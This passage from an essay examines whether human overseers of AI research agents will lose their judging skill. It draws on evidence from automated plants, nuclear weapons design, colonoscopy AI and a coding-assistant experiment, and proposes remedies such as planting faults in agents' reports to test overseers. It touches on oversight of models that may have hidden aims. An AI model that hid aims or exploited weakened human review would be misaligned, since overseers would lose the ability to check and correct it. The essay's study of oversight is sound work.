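Perhaps models will soon evaluate well too. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. In November 2025 its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and in April 2026 a newer model's did so 64% of the time. The researcher had gone wrong in every case, so the figures don't mean that models have better judgement than Anthropic's staff, but the rise is still notable. Anthropic thinks taste might be another ability that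 models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. But the judge was a copy of Claude that could see how each session had turned out, so nobody could run this test where the outcome stays unknown, as with hidden aims.

### What laboratories keep for people

Anthropic says people are still better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and seeing when an approach is a dead end. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. Building a benchmark takes some of the craft of interpretability research. Before including a benchmark in the August study, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers by hand, much as Olah and Jermyn had advised interpretability researchers to look at raw data before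 trusting a statistic.

Bowkis and colleagues describe what people would still do if automation went further. At first, people would set the targets, judge whether results hold outside the experiment, and put the evidence together. Later, agents would also invent the metrics and assemble the case that a model is safe, while people would act more like a research funder, reading reports and deciding where the money goes. By then, agents would be making most of the judgments the case depends on.

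The amount of work to judge will probably grow, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Anthropic expects human review to slow its development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and it already has Claude check proposed changes for bugs. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Anthropic could measure this because engineers already knew which bugs had caused the incidents.

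## Will the people who oversee the agents lose the skill to do so?

Anthropic and Bowkis et al. both expect people to keep judging which results to trust after agents take over most of the experiments, which assumes that people will still be able to. Experienced researchers may get worse at judging experiments once they stop running them, and newcomers may never get good at it if agents do the simple work that people used to learn from. Both would be examples of deskilling, in which people lose a skill, or never develop it, because a machine does the work that sustains it.

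### Operators who only watch

Engineers ran into this problem in automated factories decades ago. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that when a computer takes over the normal running of an industrial plant, the operator keeps whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. One of these is taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but the operator has had less practice than someone who runs a plant by hand every day.

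Bainbridge thought that knowledge of how a plant behaves fades without use, as manual skill does. People acquire it only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so an operator who learns it in a classroom won't understand or remember much of it. Some people already worried in 1983 that automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack their skills. Interpretability is probably at a similar stage, since its senior researchers learned by running their own experiments.

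Watching a process is a poor substitute for running it. Even a highly motivated person can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. A classic remedy was to make plant operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An overseer who has approved fifty sound reports from an agent might read the fifty-first without taking it in. Operators also need a feel for the plant's current state, and those who ran one by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get it. A researcher gets a similar feel for a project from weeks of small results, which an overseer who opens a finished report has not seen.

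The comparison with plant operators overstates the problem for interpretability in one respect. An operator may have only minutes to act, whereas an overseer can usually put a report aside, rerun some of the experiments and relearn a rusty technique. An expert whose skill has faded can therefore recover it if they notice they need to, but someone who never had the skill would have to learn it from scratch.

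Another of Bainbridge's points applies fully here. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, nobody can check those decisions one by one. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the human judgement the company considered inadequate.

### Weapons designers without tests

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines what would happen to a body of expertise if the work behind it stopped. The two sociologists interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who had computer programs of up to a million lines to help with design. The designers were emphatic that these programs did not remove the need for human judgement, as the sociologists recall in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The country had no more than a few dozen fully experienced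 designers, and the number was shrinking fast as people retired.

According to MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, designers formed this judgement over many years of design and testing alongside experienced colleagues. Senior colleagues reviewed each proposal. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design ended and no new generation learned from the old one, the documents would survive but much of the skill would be lost. Anyone building the weapons again would then have to partly reinvent them. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb, yet took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

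Those four years are weak evidence, because much of the effort went into producing the bomb's material rather than designing the bomb. The designers also had a motive to stress what they learned from tests, since those lessons were an argument against a test ban, but colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny that the judgement mattered.

The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes how supercomputer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion have since helped the laboratories train a new generation without full tests. But senior managers say that confidence in the weapons still ultimately rests on expert judgement, and without a full test nobody can find out directly whether the new experts' judgement is as good as their predecessors'. Overseers of interpretability research could test their judgement on questions with known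 answers, but they would face much the same problem when judging whether a model has hidden aims.

### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling among experts comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, whether the system was on depended on the date of the examination.

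| Period | AI system | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Even with the system, the doctors did no better than they had before it arrived, so it seems to help only when the comparison is limited to the later period.

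It is less clear that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with more patients may have searched less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no figures on how long the doctors searched. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could be partly chance. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more serious kind) that doctors found did not change.

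Three months is a short time to lose a skill, and these doctors had an average of nearly 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less focused and less motivated when working without AI. If so, their skill may have been intact, and they might have recovered after a few weeks without the system. There is also evidence against deskilling. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign about such systems.

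### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which newcomers to a software library learned it with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic recruited 52 mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for over a year but did not know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, they built two features with Trio and then took a quiz. They knew the quiz was coming, but Anthropic encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

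According to the summary *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, people with the assistant scored 50% on average and people without it 67%. The assistant saved only about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The size of the effect on the quiz was

*d* = (67 − 50) / *s* = 0.738

where *s* is the typical spread of scores within a group, here about 23 points. This is a large effect, but the groups overlapped. If the scores follow a bell curve, just under a quarter of the people with AI did better than the average person without it.

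Shen and Tamkin found losses in conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, which people need to check an agent's code. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports that participants without AI ran into more errors specific to the Trio library, and that these errors apparently helped them understand it. This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn from acting and getting feedback. When an agent fixes an error, the person gets a working program but may never learn what went wrong.

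The quiz came straight after the task, so the gap might have closed later. InfoQ (2026) quotes Tom Smykowski's objection that the experiment was about learning something new, not programming in general. That objection is fair, but the concern still applies to interpretability, because its methods change so often that even experienced researchers spend a lot of time learning new ones.

Neither the Polish study nor the programming experiment measured interpretability researchers, whose situation differs in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Several of the skills an overseer needs take weeks or months of feedback to learn, according to Nanda, so an experiment lasting an afternoon would not detect their loss.

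### Where would new experts come from?

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) link the supply of experts to a weakness of the agents. Language models learn from a published record that omits much practical know-how and most failed attempts. Bisht and colleagues argue that training on more of this record cannot teach models what it leaves out, such as when to give up on a hypothesis. They cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26% of cases.

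The missing records can be valuable. Bisht and colleagues describe a model that other researchers trained on one laboratory's unpublished records of failed attempts to make chemical compounds. It predicted the right conditions for making new compounds better than both experienced chemists and models trained on the published literature.

This expertise is missing from publications because people acquire it by doing research rather than reading about it. Bisht and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, the world would eventually stop producing experts if people handed all research over to agents. People would then have to treat an agent as an oracle when it reported something unexpected. Bisht and colleagues call this part of their discussion speculative. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also raises the question of who will have the expertise to steer agents,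 and adds that relying on AI for ideas may weaken the motivation that draws young scientists to research.

Agents could fill part of the gap in the record. Researchers rarely write up a failed experiment, but software can log every one an agent runs, so a laboratory could soon have more records of failure than people ever kept. Models in TasteVal also became good at choosing experiments without anyone telling them how. But a log doesn't contain an expert's opinion of which failures were informative. Bisht and colleagues propose capturing this knowledge by recording laboratory work and having experienced researchers annotate it.

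Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* likewise says that models lack tacit knowledge, and discusses the skill files that users write to adapt agents to their own work. Experts must write both the annotations and the files. If Bisht and colleagues are right about the future supply of experts, laboratories should collect experts' verdicts while they still have plenty of people who learned by doing the work.

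### Does an overseer need the old skills?

Perhaps future overseers can do without much of what today's researchers know. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and people don't check calculators that way. Patching 144 attention heads one at a time may be a similar skill that overseers could lose without harm. But they do need to be able to tell whether the agent chose a suitable contrasting input.

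People may learn to choose good contrasting inputs partly by patching with bad ones. Someone who has never looked at how GPT-2 splits years into tokens has little reason to ask about it when an agent reports a result. Bisht and colleagues point out that schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. Nobody knows which routine tasks in interpretability teach judgement, so a laboratory that gives all of them to agents is taking a risk it can't estimate.

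Agents could also become good teachers. The Decoder reports that mental effort was the key to learning in the programming experiment, and that developers could keep learning if they used AI only for conceptual questions. An agent could have a newcomer predict the result of every experiment before showing it, much as Nanda has researchers predict their mentor's comments. A newcomer could get more feedback this way in a month than from a year of running experiments alone. However, people under pressure to finish will be tempted to ask for the answer. An agent also can't reliably teach judgement that it lacks, such as how to pick out the most important findings.

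A more radical possibility is that overseers never need to run experiments, because interactional expertise, Collins's term for mastery of a field's language without its practice, would be enough. In the interview by Fetz and Collins, Collins explains that this idea departs from Wittgenstein by separating a community's language from its practice. He and his colleague Robert Evans hold that people with this expertise can make sound judgements about the field. Overseers might learn to judge interpretability research by spending years talking with people who do it.

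The immersion has to be deep, though. Collins tried to study the theory of amorphous semiconductors but gave up after about 12 interviews because he couldn't understand the science. Someone who can pass for a physicist in conversation may also still be unable to find the mistake in an experiment.

A bigger problem is that interactional expertise depends on other people's practice. The gravitational-wave physicists Collins talked to were building detectors, and they knew from that work which results to suspect. The first overseers who don't run experiments could learn from colleagues who used to run them. Their successors would learn from people who had only talked about experiments, or from agents. Interactional expertise could therefore reduce the number of people who need hands-on practice, but probably not to zero.

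### Keeping in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. Bisht and colleagues want researchers in training to do hands-on experiments and reproduce known results, even when a model has already predicted the outcome correctly. Both remedies are easy to adapt to interpretability because experiments on small models need no special equipment.

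Reproducing a known result gives a learner quick feedback. It also avoids the experimenter's regress, because the learner can judge the experiment by a result that others have already established. But someone who knows what result to expect may stop looking for mistakes as soon as it appears. Small networks built from known programs would be better practice, since a supervisor can keep the answer secret until the learner has committed to an explanation. Another good exercise would be to reproduce a published result that is partly wrong, such as the description of the previous-token head in Pythia.

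Bainbridge recognised that simulated problems can't cover faults nobody knows about, so for those she recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. She also thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Overseers who learn their job from a checklist would be in this position, because an agent can apply the checklist too. Their training would be more useful if it focused on what the checklist leaves out, such as whether the control was the right one.

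Experts need a different kind of practice, because they already know the exercises. They could work on a real problem without help before reading the agent's report on it, and then compare their results with the agent's. This keeps the skill in use and gives the laboratory an independent check on the agent, but it also adds work. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that scientists may be unable to review enough of what agents produce in their own field, and every hour of unaided practice leaves less time for review.

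Laboratories could also require agents to work in ways that people can follow. Bainbridge recommended this for computers that operators have to monitor in detail, even when other methods would be more efficient. In alignment research, this might mean giving up some of the agents' best methods, such as the one that Wen and colleagues described as alien.

The need for practice grows as agents improve. Operators get little experience of handling failures when their plant almost never fails, so Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might require the most training. A laboratory will also find this training hardest to justify when its agents are good, because nearly every report that its researchers check will be sound.

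A laboratory could test whether its overseers are losing their skill by planting a fault in some of the agents' reports and recording how many of these faults the overseers find, which would be equivalent to the doctors' detection rate. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it, but a little extra distrust would probably do less harm in research than in a control room.

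Small losses of skill would be hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall like the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a laboratory would need about 800 reports with a planted fault before the change and 800 after it. If each report takes 2.2 hours, as it did for the experts who evaluated research for Bai and colleagues, that comes to about 3,600 hours. Detecting a fall from 67% to 50% would take only about 130 reports in each period, or less than 600 hours in all.
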